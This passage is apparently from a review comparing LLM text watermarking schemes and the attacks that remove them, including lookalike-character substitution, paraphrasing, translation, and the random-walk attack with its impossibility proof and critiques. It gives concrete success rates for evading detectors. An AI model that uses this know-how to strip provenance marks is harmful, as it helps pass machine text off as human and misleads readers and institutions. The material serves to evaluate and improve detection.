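Design choices other than context also matter. The Gumbel scheme survived typing errors far better than KGW or the Unbiased Watermark, although all three depend on the preceding words. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the Gumbel scheme's stronger signal in each token, which allows detection from fewer intact tokens. They attribute the Unbiased Watermark's weakness to its "hard" rule, which rejects half the probability at each step, so the detector reconstructs the wrong half if the preceding words change. But the Gumbel rule is at least as hard because it allows only one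 token, so hardness can't be the full explanation. Different context sizes could also account for part of the gap.

Liang and colleagues write that EXP is more vulnerable to translation than to DIPPER because translation changes the text's length, but their figures show the opposite.

### Breaking tokens without changing words

*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the way a detector splits text into tokens. A reader may not notice when a lookalike character replaces a letter in the middle of a word, but the tokenizer no longer recognises the word and typically splits it into at least three tokens. The edit also disturbs the next h positions, so it can affect h + 3 positions, compared with h + 1 for an ordinary replacement. With h = 1, that is four positions instead of two.

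The table compares random synonym replacement with random character changes when each alters 10% of the tokens in text from OPT-1.3B. The removal figures use the thresholds that each scheme's designers recommend, while AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Scheme | Removed by synonyms | Removed by character changes | AUC after character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, h = 1 | 2% | 22% | 0.999 |
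| Unigram | 5% | 8% | 1.000 |
| SynthID-Text | 7% | 14% | 0.990 |
| DiPmark | 59% | 66% | 0.971 |
| Unbiased | 57% | 67% | 0.972 |

Light editing had high raw removal rates against DiPmark and the Unbiased Watermark, but their detectors still scored an attacked text above an unmarked one 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). Much of the apparent removal therefore comes from strict detection thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more of these texts, though the AUC doesn't show how many would be caught at a 1% false positive rate.

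Unigram texts also escape detection at the default threshold after heavier editing, though a different threshold could still catch many of them. When character changes altered half the tokens, 91% of the texts escaped, but the AUC was still 0.96. For SynthID-Text, the AUC fell to 0.55, so changing the threshold would not help.

A provider can undo some character changes, but not a paraphrase. Software that restores the original letters before detection also restores the original tokens and the watermark. Zhaoxi Zhang and co-authors argue that an attacker can get around any fixed correction by choosing another kind of change, and they report that a mixture of changes defeated the defences they tried. Readers would notice some of these changes, such as typing errors and missing letters, if they affected half the words, although the researchers describe all of them as visually imperceptible.

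### When an unmarked text counts as marked

A strict definition of removal can make a watermark look robust. In *Vaporizer* (2026), Ng and colleagues tested nine simple attacks on SynthID-Text, and the best one succeeded only 14% of the time. They counted an attack as successful only if the average of the secret bits fell below 0.5. Unmarked text from the same model averaged 0.501, so about half of it would have counted as watermarked under this test.

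Unmarked scores had a standard deviation of 0.009. If they follow a normal curve, a threshold of about 0.522 would give a false positive rate of 1%. Li and colleagues' thresholds for SynthID-Text ranged from 0.510 to 0.523. The fourth column below shows how many attacked texts would fall under 0.522, estimated from the reported averages and standard deviations. The original marked texts contained 2.3 grammatical errors on average.

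| Attack | Average score | Below 0.5 (reported) | Below 0.522 (estimated) | Grammatical errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.510 | 11% | 91% | 24.4 |
| Word swapping | 0.512 | 9% | 87% | 9.9 |
| Translation via German | 0.526 | 2% | 38% | 2.2 |
| Pegasus paraphraser | 0.538 | 14% | 34% | 0.1 |

With a realistic threshold, the attacks look far more effective and their ranking changes. Pegasus had the highest reported success because its scores varied most, from 0.425 to 0.650, although its average stayed high. Synonym replacement would remove most of the watermarks but produce about ten times as many errors as the original, so few of those texts would be usable.

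Ng and colleagues judged Unigram the most resistant of their three schemes on similar grounds. They counted an attack as successful only if the z-score fell below 0, which paraphrasing with Pegasus achieved for only 23% of Unigram texts. But none of the paraphrased texts scored above 3.54, so all of them would have gone undetected at the usual threshold of 4.

The third scheme was Fairoze and colleagues' publicly detectable signature, which either verifies or fails, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. All nine attacks removed it from every text, even though Ng and colleagues left the signed opening unchanged.

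### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask whether any watermark could survive every efficient attacker. They call a watermark strong if no such attacker can remove it without significantly lowering the text's quality. Their theorem shows that no strong watermark exists if the attacker has two things:

- A quality judge that can tell whether a new response to the prompt is at least as good as the original.
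- A way to make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that can eventually lead from any good response to any other.

The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the judge approves, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good responses. After enough steps, the walk "mixes", meaning its position no longer depends on where it began.

Neither the changes nor the judge uses the secret key, so once the walk has mixed, the final text is almost independent of the key. The detector then flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text, which is rarely if the scheme has a low false positive rate. The argument does not depend on green lists, tournaments or sentence meaning, so it applies to every family in this comparison.

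The attacker also has more freedom than a paraphraser. A student who wants to remove a watermark from an essay doesn't need to keep its argument, as long as the new essay would earn the same grade. Scrubbing in the usual sense also requires preserving the original meaning, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a unique solution in a fixed format. The random walk can't reach another good answer in that case, but the provider can't embed a watermark either. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that the assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve, because better models can judge more kinds of output.

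In tests on news text from Llama 2 7B, the attack used a small language model to replace short spans and either GPT-3.5 or a model trained on quality ratings as the judge. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. For the position-keyed EXP, the p-value rose from below 0.0002 to 0.31. Even a lenient detector, with a 5% false positive rate, would miss text with any of these post-attack values.

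GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall preference. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the walk both removed the watermark and preserved the text's quality.

### How far the random walk gets in practice

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, challenge both assumptions. The number of steps needed for mixing is at most on the order of

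(1 / (1 − g)) × log(1 / (πε)),

where g measures how slowly the walk forgets its starting point, π is the long-run probability of the least likely text, and ε is the amount of dependence on the starting point that the attacker will accept. If g is very close to 1, the walk could take an impractical number of steps. Nobody can calculate g directly for real text because there are too many possible responses.

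The researchers therefore tested mixing indirectly. They took two responses to the same prompt, ran a random walk from one of them, and asked language models which response the altered text came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, even after 1,000 single-word edits or 100 rewrites of the whole document. Small edits may also not connect some good responses at all, because turning one well-written story into a completely different one could require passing through incoherent mixtures of the two.

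This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but it doesn't show that the watermark survived. Mixing is sufficient to remove the watermark but not necessary. For example, a paraphrased essay can lose every trace of the key and still keep the topic and argument that make its origin obvious.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured removal directly on KGW, SIR and Adaptive, a scheme that marks text only where the model has plenty of choice. The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time, averaged over seven ways of changing the text. Ten volunteers then reviewed up to 20 texts with the watermark removed for each combination of scheme and method, and judged about 40% of them to be at least as good as the originals. Adjusting for quality reduced the average success rate to 10%.

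Results varied widely around that average. Single-word edits never removed the Adaptive watermark, while rewriting SIR texts one sentence at a time removed 75% of watermarks, or 49% after the quality adjustment. An attacker would choose the best method for the scheme, or the best general method if the scheme were unknown, so an average that includes weak methods understates the risk.

The objection about the quality judge is stronger. The best automatic judge had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 77% against human ratings. A walk relies on hundreds of its judgements, so small errors can accumulate. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and better judges would weaken this objection.

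Rewriting attacks can also be slow. One method of rewriting the whole document took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for a walk of 100 steps. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is not the most efficient way to remove existing watermarks.

*MarkSec* tested a version of the same walk, limited to 200 attempted steps per text. On the four schemes in the first comparison above, it removed the watermark and kept acceptable quality in 33% to 45% of web texts on average. A single rewrite by a general language model did so in 69% to 82%. The practical objections therefore weaken the case for the random walk as an attack, but a provider can take little reassurance from them because a single rewrite works better.
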